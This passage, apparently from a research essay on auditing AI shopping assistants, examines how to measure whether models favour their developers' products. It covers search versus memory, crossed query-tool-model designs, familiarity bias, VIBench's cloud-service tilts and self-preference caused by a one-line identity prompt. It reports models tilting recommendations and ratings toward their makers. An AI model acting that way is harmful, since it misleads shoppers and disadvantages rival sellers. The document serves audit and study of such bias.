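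The average includes both increases and decreases. Search increased the slope for insurance questions by 0.81 on GPT and by 0.91 on Perplexity, which almost never named an insurer without searching. It reduced the slope by 0.34 for sport on Perplexity and by 0.16 for travel on GPT.

Search can change the recommendations even when the slope stays the same. Search Engine Land's *80% of ChatGPT product recommendations change when search is enabled* reports a study by Jeff Oxford of Visibility Labs that covered 20,000 responses. Only 19.8% of the products that ChatGPT recommended without search also appeared with search. For products that ChatGPT had named in all ten runs without search, the figure was 15.8%, so random variation is unlikely to explain most of the change. The two findings are compatible because search could replace one famous brand's product with another's, or an old model with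 a newer one from the same brand, and popular brands would keep their advantage.

Subtracting the search-off rate from the search-on rate still doesn't separate memory from the web, because turning search on only permits a model to search. Gemini did so in 44% of its search-on answers, so most of those answers came from memory too. In the answers where it did search, the slope was 0.95, compared with 1.34 with search off. But Gemini controlled when it searched, and it may have searched more on questions that would have produced a flatter slope anyway. The buyer descriptions also affected how often it searched, from 61% of answers without a description to 37–42% with one.

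Commercial tracking data can mix answers based on search with answers from the model's memory without making this obvious. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* describes a tracker that, to save money, lets ChatGPT and Claude search only once a week for each brand. Between those searches, both models answer from memory. If ChatGPT mentions a speaker more often one day than the day before, the tracker may just have switched search on.

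The model's memory still affects its recommendations when search is on, because it helps determine the queries. Suppose the operator's model recommends the operator's speaker in 50% of answers with search off and 50% with search on. The pages may have had no influence, or the model may have searched for the speaker by name and followed the favourable pages it found. The difference is zero in both cases, but in the second, a neutral query might have found pages that lowered the rate to 20%.

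### Recommendations with no visible source

Another approach is to measure the share of recommendations that the search doesn't seem to account for. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) call this the "pure-priors share" in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*. It is the proportion of recommendations for which the brand appeared neither in the model's queries for that answer nor in the domain names, titles or snippets of the results.

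The share was 8–12% for GPT-5.4, 21–29% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and 43–52% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The researchers' leading interpretation is that the Claude models rely more on training, but they don't treat this mechanism as established. They did not log the full text of the pages that the models opened, so they could have missed brands that appeared further down a page. They could also have missed brands that a page called by another name. Both gaps would raise the share, so it could overestimate reliance on memory, although the researchers describe it as a lower bound.

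For a dispute about favouritism, the larger problem is that a brand's presence in a query counts as evidence of retrieval. If a model recalls a speaker made by its own developer, searches for it by name and recommends it, the speaker isn't counted in the pure-priors share. A low share therefore doesn't rule out this kind of favouritism, which a fixed-context test also misses.

The paper's data suggest that this matters. In a sample of 50 GPT-5.4-mini runs with low reasoning effort, 78 of the 110 queries that named a brand (71%) were in the first batch of searches. With high effort, 95 of 159 were (60%). Jack and colleagues take this as evidence that OpenAI's models rely on retrieval. But the model wrote the first batch before it had any results, so unless the user's question named those brands, they probably came from memory. The comparison with Claude may therefore partly reflect whether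 memory acts in the queries or in the answer, and not only how much each model uses it. The researchers did not run the same check on Claude. They work at Unusual, and this paper also draws marketing advice from the results.

Estimates of how many brands lack a source also depend heavily on where researchers look.

| Source | OpenAI model | Where the researchers looked for the brand | Brands not found there |
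|---|---|---|---|
| *What Drives AI Citations?* | GPT-5.4 nano | Pages that the answer cited | 46% |
| Jack and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Queries, domain names, titles and snippets | 21–29% |
| Monaco and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Full text of the sources that the API returned | None confirmed; 4.5% not checkable |

This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models and questions differ. The 46% in the first row would probably fall if the check included every page the model consulted, because ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited only three. Monaco and colleagues also point out that finding a brand's name in a source does not show that the source caused the mention, nor does failing to find it show that the mention came from memory.

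### Separating content, retrieval and model knowledge

*What Drives AI Citations?* measures each part of the process separately. Its main dataset covers 90 days of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to 651 questions about home internet in the United States.

To measure the effect of content, it compares pages only with other pages on the same website:

$$y_{pw} = \alpha_w + \mathbf{x}_{pw}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta} + \varepsilon_{pw}$$

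Here $y_{pw}$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of citations for page $p$ on website $w$. The term $\alpha_w$ captures what all pages on that website share, such as its reputation, $\mathbf{x}_{pw}$ lists the page's features, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ gives their effects. Including $\alpha_w$ changes some conclusions. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations, but within a website they had 3.4% fewer, though this difference was not significant. The blocks were more common on websites that engines already cited often.

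To measure retrieval, the researchers sent the same questions to OpenAI's API another 13 times and recorded the search queries the model wrote and the list of pages that came back. All 22,315 pages that ChatGPT cited in these replays appeared in the returned lists. The queries varied so much that two sets written for the same question on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%.

The study measured the model's knowledge by its recommendations from memory. Websites that the model had named without searching ranked 1.38 times higher in its search results and had 1.6 times the odds of a citation at the same rank. They supplied 47% of ChatGPT's citations. Sites that the model had named for a different question supplied 25%, so some of those citations would have gone to well-known sites anyway.

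Finally, the researchers held the input fixed and changed one thing at a time. In one experiment, they told the model that the brand names on a set of product profiles were random and carried no information. The same profile still reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

The three parts are linked, so they can't be treated as separate shares of a total. Retrieval explained far more of the variation in citations than page features did, but it depends on the queries, which depend partly on the model's knowledge. The paper presents the full chain, from memory to query to page to recommendation, as a hypothesis, because well-known brands also differ from others in size and coverage. An auditor also can't tell from the replays whether a favourable set of pages came from the model's queries or from the index, because each model used only its own search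 tool.

### Crossing queries, search tools and models

A crossed design addresses the objection by separating these steps. The auditor has each model write queries for the same questions, runs every set of queries through every search tool, and gives every resulting context to every answering model. Two models and two search tools produce eight combinations. The following rates for the operator's speaker are invented.

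| Queries written by | Search tool | Operator's model answers | Comparison model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's model | Operator's | 60% | 59% |
| Operator's model | Comparison | 52% | 51% |
| Comparison model | Operator's | 38% | 38% |
| Comparison model | Comparison | 31% | 30% |

Let $R(q, s, a)$ be the recommendation rate when model $q$ writes the queries, tool $s$ runs them and model $a$ answers. Using $o$ for the operator's version and $c$ for the comparison, the three effects are:

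$$\text{query writing} = R(o, s, a) - R(c, s, a)$$

$$\text{search index} = R(q, o, a) - R(q, c, a)$$

$$\text{answer} = R(q, s, o) - R(q, s, c)$$

Each comparison changes one component and keeps the other two the same. In the table, changing the queries shifts the recommendation rate by 21 or 22 percentage points, changing the search tool by 7 or 8, and changing the answering model by no more than 1. A fixed-context test on any one of the four sets of pages would find almost no favouritism, even though the operator's complete assistant recommends the speaker twice as often as the comparison assistant (60% versus 30%). As with the two-way split between model and pages, the size of each effect can depend on which components the auditor changes first.

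The "search index" effect includes both the index's contents and the tool's ranking rules. To separate them, the auditor would need the full list of pages the tool found before ranking them.

An auditor who finds a large query-writing effect should check what causes it before calling it favouritism. The auditor can delete the maker's name from the queries, run them again through the same tool and give both sets of pages to the same answering model. If the effect disappears, the name was responsible, but if it remains, something else about the queries favours the speaker, such as a focus on small size. The auditor should also check how often each model searches for rivals by name, because a model that searches for every famous brand may give all of them a similar boost.

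Later searches complicate the design because the model can react to earlier results. In Monaco and colleagues' study, between 34% and 39% of the brands in GPT's answers first appeared in its queries after the first search. If the auditor saves all the queries a model wrote with one tool and runs them through another, the later queries will reflect pages that the second tool never returned. The auditor can instead run only the first round of queries through every tool, or let each model search freely with each tool, as Xiao and Yu did with their single tool, and save the pages it ends up with. Free searching is closer to normal use, but the query-writing effect then includes how the model reacts to what it finds.

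The crossed design also leaves out the decision to search, because every combination gives the model documents. That decision can bias recommendations too. For example, the operator's model might answer from memory when its memory favours its maker and search otherwise. The auditor should therefore record how often each model chooses to search for each question, and include its answers without documents for the cases where it doesn't search.

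### What an outside auditor needs

Testing the answer step requires only ordinary API access, but testing query writing requires the exact queries. According to *What Drives AI Citations?*, OpenAI's API returns the queries with the list of sources, while Gemini's returns the queries and the sources it used but not a ranked list. The paper could not replay Perplexity at all. Of the three engines in Monaco and colleagues' study, only GPT's API showed the order of the searches.

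ChatGPT's website also sends its search queries to the user's browser, where Mohanadasan read them. SALT.agency found data there on how ChatGPT classifies each message, including whether it needs a web search. In August 2026, OpenAI renamed the field that contains the queries, and it could remove the field at any time.

The search tools are harder to test. Independent tools such as Exa and Brave can run queries from any model, but an operator's own tool normally receives its queries from the operator's model. An auditor could instruct that model to send an exact query and check the log to see whether it complied. If the model rewrites the query, the operator would have to give the auditor direct access to the tool. The auditor also needs the text that the tool passed to the model, not just the web addresses.

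Comparing two models from the same company can give an early indication of how much search behaviour matters. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Default & Premium Models Search The Web Differently* reports a Writesonic analysis that found GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.3 Instant shared only 7% of their cited sources on the same prompts. Brand websites received 56% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's citations and 8% of GPT-5.3 Instant's. The report attributes this to how the models search, but the models might also have cited different pages from similar results. The full search results for each query would show which explanation is right.

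An auditor can still run the crossed design without the operator's help, using only independent search tools. The auditor can then find out whether the operator's model writes queries that favour its maker's speaker, but not how much those queries affect the live assistant, because the operator's own index might return more or fewer pages about the speaker than those tools do.

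## Favouring the developer or favouring familiar brands

Premise 3 is that a model with no tie to the operator would choose the operator's product less often. This is hard to test for large operators because their products are also famous. If the operator's model prefers the operator's kitchen speaker to an identical one from an obscure company, it may favour its developer, but it may also have a familiarity bias, ranking any brand it recognises above an unknown one when the content is equal. Swapping the names on the pages shows that the name affects the choice, but not whether the cause is developer bias or familiarity bias.

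### One known brand among nine invented ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou measured how strong familiarity bias can be. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and active ingredients. A model that ignored the names would pick the real brand about 10% of the time. The three models picked the real brand in all 670 valid trials, in both English and Chinese.

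On average, a small rating advantage was enough to break this dominance. In a test with only two products, the invented brand won 6% of trials when the ratings were equal and 64% when its rating was 0.1 stars higher. Chu and Hou drew a straight line between those results to put the break-even point at 0.075 stars. But the models differed widely. With the 0.1-star advantage, the invented brand won 92% of trials on GPT and 83% on Gemini, but only 22% on Claude. Larger advantages raised its share on Claude to no more than about 43%, so Claude had no break-even point in the range tested.

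The paper attributes 82.4% of the variation in rankings to product specifications and only 1.2% to brand. Those shares depend on how widely the researchers varied the specifications. Among products of middling quality, the real brand had an average rank of 1.50 out of ten and the invented brands 5.62. Competing speakers in the same price range are often closely matched, so brand may account for much more than 1.2% of the variation in their rankings.

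The familiar brand also regained its advantage when every seller used the same persuasive language. The real brand's share fell from 100% to 19.8% when one invented brand claimed support from a clinical trial, but recovered to 93.8% when all nine invented brands did. An auditor who optimises every product in the same way may therefore remove the advantage of better writing but not the advantage of a famous operator.

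The models might have been avoiding unknown names rather than favouring known ones. Chu and Hou argue against this because a small rating advantage was enough to overcome the effect, and because Anker's cables were harder to displace than Duracell's batteries. These results make a severe penalty for unknown names unlikely, but a mild one would produce much the same results, and cables and batteries differ in more than their leading brand. When Monaco and colleagues swapped brand names, even little-known real brands ranked above invented ones.

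None of the brands in these tests belongs to a company that makes AI models, and the design could not reveal favouritism even if one did. If a developer's speaker were the only real product on the list, every model would probably pick it every time, so the developer's own model couldn't pick it more often than the others. An auditor who tested only that model would find a 100% preference for its developer's product, and one who added comparison models would find no gap, whether or not the model favoured its developer.

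A more informative list would contain famous speakers from several companies, including some that make AI models. If only fame mattered, and the models were equally familiar with the brands, they should all rank the speakers in roughly the same order. A model that favoured its own maker would rank that maker's speaker higher than the other models do.

Some models also have a stronger familiarity bias than others, as Claude did in the rating test. An auditor can allow for this by measuring how each model treats another famous brand:

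$$\text{excess} = [p(o, b_o) - p(c, b_o)] - [p(o, b_f) - p(c, b_f)]$$

Here $p$ is the rate at which a model picks a brand over the same little-known rival when the pages are equal. The operator's model is $o$ and the comparison model is $c$. The operator's speaker is $b_o$, and $b_f$ is an equally famous speaker from a company with no tie to either model. In an invented example, the operator's model picks the operator's speaker in 70% of runs and the comparison model picks it in 55%, a gap of 15 points. For the other famous speaker, the rates are 68% and 54%, a gap of 14 points. The excess is 1 point, so nearly all of the 15-point gap comes from the operator's model having a stronger preference for famous brands in general.

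### Famous brands that models pass over

Fame helps a brand less when a model recommends products from memory. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* found very limited evidence of popularity bias. For cordless drills and hiking jackets, the models tended to favour higher-end brands over mass-market ones.

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found a similar pattern in 102 models. He asked them to name a brand in each of 42 categories and, in separate conversations, to recommend some brands and then pick one. In 26 categories, the brand the models picked most often differed from the one they named most often. For example, they most often named Nike but picked Brooks, and named Google's Chrome browser but picked Firefox.

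This doesn't contradict Chu and Hou's result, because Brooks and Firefox are also familiar to the models, and Parikh's questions did not hold the products' qualities equal. But it does mean a product's market share is a poor guide to what an unaffiliated model would choose. If a Google model recommended Chrome at half the rate of its market share, it could still be recommending Chrome far more often than other models do.

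### Three benchmarks for a neutral choice

An auditor can compare a model's recommendations with the products' measured merit, with the choices of comparison models, or with an even split between products that have equal content. These benchmarks can give different but valid results for the same model. In an invented example, the operator's model recommends the operator's speaker over a rival's in 50% of questions. In performance tests, the speaker is the better match for 40% of them, so the model's tilt toward it is 10 points relative to measured merit. Comparison models recommend it in 47%, so the tilt relative to them is 3 points. In a separate test where the two speakers have equal descriptions, the model picks the operator's in 56% of runs, which is 6 points above an even split.

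Dubash and Friedler judged merit by measured performance, using prompts about coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational matters. The 0.2-position tilt they found is equivalent to moving the developer's product up one place in one of every five rankings. Performance tests leave out qualities that a buyer may reasonably care about, such as price and ease of use, and someone has to decide how much each test counts. There may be no agreed test for how good a kitchen speaker sounds.

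Comparing rankings with test results also can't distinguish a model's favouritism towards its developer from a preference for familiar brands. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all famous, so a model that overrated all three at the expense of lesser-known companies would rank its own developer higher than test results justify. OpenAI's models showed the strongest tilt towards their own developer, but OpenAI may also be the best known of the three. Comparing how each model ranks all three companies would help, because fame should raise OpenAI's products in rankings by Google's models as well as by OpenAI's.

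Comparing the model's choices with those of other models accounts for familiarity better, provided that those models recognise the brand equally well. But they may all be wrong. If every model overrates the operator's speaker, the measured tilt is zero, although shoppers still get bad advice and the rival still loses sales. Replacing the operator's model with another one wouldn't help the shoppers or the rival.

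Using identical listings avoids the need to decide which product is better, but an even split is a questionable standard when one brand is unknown. A shopper might sensibly prefer the established company because it is more likely to honour the warranty, yet this benchmark treats that preference as bias. The benchmark is more convincing when both brands are well known and have similar reputations.

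### How economists test for self-preferencing

Economists face a similar problem when they study self-preferencing, in which a platform such as Amazon gives its own products better positions than comparable ones from other sellers. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) describes a media investigation that found Amazon's private-label brands often took the top spot in search results. Later research by Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay accounted for attributes such as price, which the investigation had not done.

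Their approach is called conditioning on observables. In its simplest form, the researcher fits an equation such as

$$\text{rank}_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{own}_i + \boldsymbol{\gamma}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\text{own}_i$ is 1 if the platform owns product $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{x}_i$ lists recorded attributes such as price and rating. If rank 1 is best, a negative $\beta$ means that the platform's products rank higher than others with the same attributes. This is a form of the measured-merit benchmark. If the platform's speakers sound better and $\mathbf{x}_i$ doesn't include sound quality, $\beta$ will make a deserved advantage look like bias. A fixed-context test with equal content avoids this because the auditor controls everything on the page, though not what the model remembers about the brand.

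An outcome-based test compares a platform's ranking of products with their later success. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel applied this test to the music industry. Under their definition, a platform is biased against a type of product if that type later succeeds more than the platform's earlier assessment predicted. If songs from small labels later do better than songs from large labels that started at the same rank, the platform ranked the small labels' songs too low.

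An auditor could take cases where a shopping assistant recommended the operator's speaker and the rival's equally strongly, and compare how often buyers returned each one. If buyers returned the rival's less often, the assistant had probably overrated the operator's. Returns reflect qualities that specifications don't record, but the operator or the shops hold most of the data. Buyers may also be happier with a famous brand just because they trust it, in which case the test would count familiarity bias as good advice.

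*A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2024) derives both tests from one definition. A ranking is biased if a different ranking could produce a better result for consumers and sellers, with each group's benefit given a chosen weight. The paper compares the tests in simulations and on data from Amazon, Expedia and Spotify. It also notes that the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data that would make such work easier. The definition suits a regulator who wants to measure harm, but it doesn't distinguish favouritism from familiarity, because it counts a ranking as biased whatever the reason it falls short.

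*The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (2026) is closer to premise 3. It concerns whether a platform would give its own product the same position as a comparable product from another seller. The comparison covers both recorded attributes and the preferences revealed by consumers' choices. For AI assistants, it should also cover how familiar the brand is to the model.

### Models that choose their makers' cloud services

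The most detailed test using comparison models concerns programming. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) built VIBench, a set of 20 scenarios in which a model writes Python code that needs an outside service, such as file storage, translation or messaging. Several large providers sell a suitable service in every scenario. They tested ten models with ties to Google, Microsoft/OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, and three with no known ties to these companies (DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast).

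They call the tilt "vertical integration bias" (VIB) and estimate it as

$$\text{VIB}_m = \sum_s w_{m,s}\left(\hat{p}_{m,s} - \hat{p}_{\text{ctrl},s}\right)$$

In scenario $s$, $\hat{p}_{m,s}$ is the share of model $m$'s output that uses services from its affiliated provider, and $\hat{p}_{\text{ctrl},s}$ is the same provider's share in the output of the three unaffiliated models. Code that uses two providers counts half toward each. The weight $w_{m,s}$ is the fraction of the model's outputs that came from that scenario. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its code, compared with 28.2% for the unaffiliated models, so its VIB is 18.8 percentage points.

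In direct generation, a model wrote one piece of code from a plain request, from a program with gaps, or from a request that listed documented services. This produced 15,600 outputs. In agentic work, ten of the models used tools to build a ten-file project, for a total of 2,000 runs. The table gives the VIB in percentage points. Its last two columns compare plain requests with requests that listed alternatives.

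| Model (affiliation) | Direct, all requests | Agentic, all requests | Direct, plain → listed | Agentic, plain → listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 | +30.9 → −3.5 | +39.3 → +39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −4.5 | +16.3 | −2.7 → −10.7 | +13.1 → +19.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (Microsoft/OpenAI) | +0.5 | +6.9 | −0.9 → −2.4 | +5.3 → +8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (Microsoft/OpenAI) | +7.9 | +18.2 | +1.0 → +9.1 | +22.8 → +13.5 |
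| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 | +4.9 → +16.8 | +51.0 → +10.6 |
| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | −13.8 | not tested | −14.4 → −2.9 | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | +2.9 | +2.4 | +0.5 → +7.3 | +0.8 → +4.0 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny (IBM) | +2.6 | not tested | +1.2 → +6.5 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.0 | +3.3 | 0.0 → −0.1 | 0.0 → +6.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash (Alibaba) | +3.1 | not tested | 0.0 → +9.2 | not tested |

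In direct generation, six of the ten affiliated models had a statistically significant tilt toward their own provider, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova-2 Lite had a significant tilt away from theirs. Models from the same company can therefore differ in the direction of their tilt as well as its size. In agentic work, all seven affiliated models tilted toward their own provider.

The direct result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. The three unaffiliated models used Google's services at very different rates (33.7% for Mistral, 32.0% for DeepSeek and 18.9% for Grok). Gemini's tilt would be 13.3 points with only Mistral as the control and 28.1 with only Grok. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite and IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small used Google's services in 44.7% and 41.7% of their code, close to Gemini's 47.0%. Both companies compete with Google, so favouritism towards the developer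 can't explain their models' choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash's use of Google's services may mostly reflect a tendency that unrelated models share.

The agentic results are harder to dismiss as evidence that models favour their developers' services. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 71.4% of the comparable files and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 48.5%, while none of the other eight models exceeded 41.8%. Nova Pro used Amazon's services in 53.1%, and no other model exceeded 28.4%.

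Catal and colleagues do not treat their results as evidence of intent or of a causal preference for the developer. The services differ in popularity and maturity, and comparison with unaffiliated models only partly controls for these differences.

### What changed when the alternatives were listed

The requests that listed documented services are the part of VIBench most like a shopping assistant reading product pages. Each request named several providers in random order, gave brief details of their services, and allowed the model to use a provider that wasn't listed.

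Listing the alternatives removed Gemini 2.5 Flash's direct tilt but increased the tilt of Nova Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini. Averaged across the affiliated models, the differences between types of direct request were not statistically significant. The two IBM models and Qwen3 Coder Flash showed a clear direct tilt only when they had the list. These three models seldom used their makers' services from memory, so a preference may have had little chance to appear until the services were listed.

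In another test, the researchers removed the affiliated provider from the list but left the models free to choose it. Four models from different companies then used that provider in only 0.7% of their direct outputs, compared with 26.3% when it was on the list. Any preference these models had almost never led them to use an unlisted provider, so control over the list may matter more than the model's bias.

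List order also had a large effect in agentic work. These models used the affiliated provider in 67.3% of files when it was listed first and 30.2% when it was listed last. These are raw rates, and unaffiliated models might react to order in the same way.

### From cloud services to kitchen speakers

These tilts are probably not the same size in shopping. Code has to run, which gives a model a good reason to choose a service whose interface appeared often in its training data, but no similar reason applies to choosing a speaker. VIBench's requests also lacked customer ratings and prices, and in Chu and Hou's tests even small differences in such information often outweighed brand. On the other hand, a shopper expects the assistant to compare products, while a programmer who asks for working code may not notice that the model has chosen a provider.

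One agentic result could plausibly carry over to shopping. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file of a project, Google also accounted for 90.3% of its choices in four later files that did different jobs. An assistant that picks the operator's speaker might then pick the operator's lights and doorbell. But staying with one provider can be sensible, since it means fewer accounts and compatibility problems. To test for favouritism, an auditor would need to check whether the assistant sticks with a rival's products just as consistently after starting with the rival's speaker.

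Parikh provides a more direct comparison for consumer products. When he asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. Claude's fame can't easily explain a gap that large, because the other models can also recognise Claude. But a chatbot may just name the assistant the user is already talking to, and its information about its own identity may affect the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 helped Parikh run the tests and draft the paper.

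The same study found that Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. Parikh concludes that AI companies' models do not favour their makers' other products, but his only examples are from Google. A smart speaker is a separate product, but it often runs the maker's own assistant, so a preference for Claude-like products could extend to it.

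### Country of origin

If a model favours products from its developer's country, it may favour its developer's products too, without any special preference for that company. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) using ChoiceEval, which generates questions for nine types of buyer, such as budget-conscious or health-focused. In March 2025, they asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 a total of 2,070 questions on ten topics and recorded the first five recommendations in each answer.

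For each topic and type of buyer, they compared two regions using

$$\text{LOR} = \log\left(\frac{n_a + 0.5}{n_b + 0.5}\right)$$

where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of recommendations for the two regions. Adding 0.5 avoids dividing by zero. A value of 0 means equal numbers, and a value of 1.5 means about 4.5 times as many recommendations for the first region.

The two American models favoured American brands and institutions in most comparisons, while the Chinese model, DeepSeek, favoured them less strongly overall. The developers' locations could explain this difference, but the results for individual topics don't fit a simple national preference. For running shoes, DeepSeek favoured American brands over Asian ones more strongly than either American model (2.21, against 1.98 for GPT and 1.91 for Gemini). All three models strongly favoured American universities over Asian ones. American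 brands' presence in English-language text is a more plausible explanation for these cases, particularly as the researchers asked every question in English.

Equal numbers from each region are also not a natural benchmark, because one region may have more or better products. Rienecker and colleagues therefore checked the results against market data and published rankings. Their check on running shoes is useful, since the ten best-selling brands included four American, three European and three Asian ones. The check on weekend getaways is less convincing, because it compares the models' suggestions with the cities that attract the most international visitors, and people often spend a weekend away in their own country.

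In an earlier version of the study, *Are They Playing Favourites?*, Gemini put Google Cloud among its first five cloud services in 100% of answers, as did GPT-4o, while DeepSeek did so in 99%. Testing only Gemini would have made its result look like complete favouritism. Because the other models scored at or near 100%, Gemini could barely exceed them on this measure, as happens with one real brand among nine invented ones. An auditor would need to know how often each model put Google Cloud first.

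### Whether comparison models are independent

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. If that text praises the operator's speaker, all of the models may recommend it, and the speaker's advantage will cancel out when the auditor compares the models. That is the right result for premise 3, because the operator's training of its own model didn't cause the preference.

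A preference shared by the operator's model and the comparison model cancels out when the two are compared, which is a problem if the comparison model learned it from the operator's model. Parikh found evidence that brand preferences can spread this way. He tracked the brand picks of three open models through training and found that they changed during preference optimisation, a stage in which a model learns which of two answers is better. The training data contained almost no brand recommendations. In 260,000 pairs of answers for one family of models, the preferred answer named the models' usual pick only three times.

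OpenAI's GPT-4o had rated the answers used to train one of the three, Tulu 3. Preference optimisation moved Tulu's picks toward the brands GPT-4o favours by 8 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. Parikh had to use a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data, and he didn't test whether Tulu came to favour OpenAI's products. But if a comparison model acquired that preference from an OpenAI model's ratings, OpenAI's own model would look more neutral than it is. Searching the training data for brand names might not reveal the preference.

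Business partnerships also make it harder to separate affiliated from unaffiliated models. Catal and colleagues counted OpenAI's models as affiliated with Microsoft because Microsoft's Azure cloud offers them, but the two companies changed the terms of their partnership during the study. The researchers could classify companies only by publicly known ties, so a developer counted as unaffiliated might still rent computing power from the operator or depend on it for sales.

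An auditor should state in advance which ties disqualify a comparison model, then repeat the analysis leaving out each remaining model in turn. If the bias appears only when one particular model is included, the result depends more on the choice of that model than on the operator.

### Better knowledge of the maker's own products

The operator's model may recommend the operator's speaker because the model has more accurate information about that product. A company has good reason to train its model on its own manuals, since customers will ask the assistant for help with its products. The model may then have information that a comparison model lacks, such as the speaker's compatibility with a shopper's music service, so recommending the speaker could be good advice.

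This can still be operator favouritism if the operator chose to train its model on its own manuals and leave out rivals' public ones. The model may then recommend a rival's speaker less often because it lacks the information that the speaker works with the same service.

An auditor can test this explanation by giving every model the manuals for all the speakers and repeating the questions. If the gap between the operator's model and the comparison models closes, missing information was probably responsible, and the operator could reduce the tilt by having its live assistant retrieve rivals' manuals too. If the gap remains, better knowledge of the manuals doesn't explain it.

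## Whether a remaining tilt comes from the model, its instructions or its tools

Premise 4 is that the auditor tested the configuration that shoppers use. Many fixed-context tests send plain requests to a model's API, but shoppers use an app in which the operator has told the model its name and maker, given it tools and described its skills. If any of those additions changes which kitchen speaker the model picks, an API test can miss a tilt in the app's recommendations or find one that shoppers never see.

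A tilt that remains after the auditor holds the pages constant can come from the model's weights (the parameters set by training), from the identity stated in its system prompt, or from the rest of the deployment layer. The stated identity is usually one line, such as "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." It needs its own test because a company can write that line without expecting it to affect recommendations.

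| Possible source | What the auditor changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model | The pages, the tools and a system prompt that names no maker |
| Stated identity | The line that names the model and its maker | The model, the pages, the tools and every other instruction |
| Rest of the deployment layer | One instruction, tool or skill description at a time | The model, the pages and the identity line |

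Many published comparisons change the model, its instructions and its tools all at once. Amplifying compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two programs in which a model writes software for the user. It gave both the same prompts and code repositories and collected 1,470 answers about which software tools to use. Any difference between the two programs' answers could come from the model or from the program around it.

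Programmers call that surrounding program a harness, and an auditor can vary it separately. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 programming tasks in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 on the same tasks in OpenAI's. Both models also did the tasks in deepagents, which works with models from several companies. Neither model solved clearly more tasks on average in its maker's harness than in deepagents. An auditor could reuse this design and count recommendations instead of solved tasks. Comparing the two models inside deepagents would isolate the effect of the weights, and comparing one model across two harnesses would isolate the effect of the harness.

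Two harnesses can have equal success rates and still lead to different choices. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that switching harnesses changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, but changed the amount of text it processed per solved task by a factor of up to 40. They recommend that researchers publish the full harness specification with any comparison of models. This is even more important in an audit of favouritism, because a single sentence in the specification may cause the tilt.

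### One line of identity

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji discovered the effect of stated identity by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave chatbots a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two model names beside each. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names 87–98% of the time. When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through the API, it favoured its own name 51% of the time against Claude and 53% against Gemini, indistinguishable from an even split.

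The website's system prompt identified the model, but the API request did not. Without that line, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash identified themselves so unreliably that both answered "Claude 2.0" when asked which version of Claude they were. The researchers then added one line giving either the model's true identity or a competitor's. The table shows how often the answers favoured the company that actually made the model.

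| Model and comparison | True identity in the prompt | Competitor's identity in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% |

The mention of a name alone doesn't explain the result, because telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" often increased its preference for the other model. The effect also appeared with "Kingo", an invented model from an invented company, so it can't have depended on anything the models had learned about that brand. Fame still limited the effect in some cases. Gemini preferred Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to OpenAI's Sam Altman in 96% of pairings under its true identity and 95% under the false one.

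Lehr and colleagues also argue that the models weren't just playing a role, because telling them to be neutral hardly reduced the preference. This is weaker evidence, since a model could play the assigned character and still fail to follow the neutrality instruction. But a shopper gets the same recommendation whether or not the model is playing a role.

Word associations are very different from product advice, so the researchers also posed as executives asking for an opinion on a job candidate, a security product or a hospital chatbot. Each option was tied to one of two models, such as a candidate who had praised one and dismissed the other. In 20 of 24 tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the higher rating to the option that matched their stated identity. The differences were small, often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

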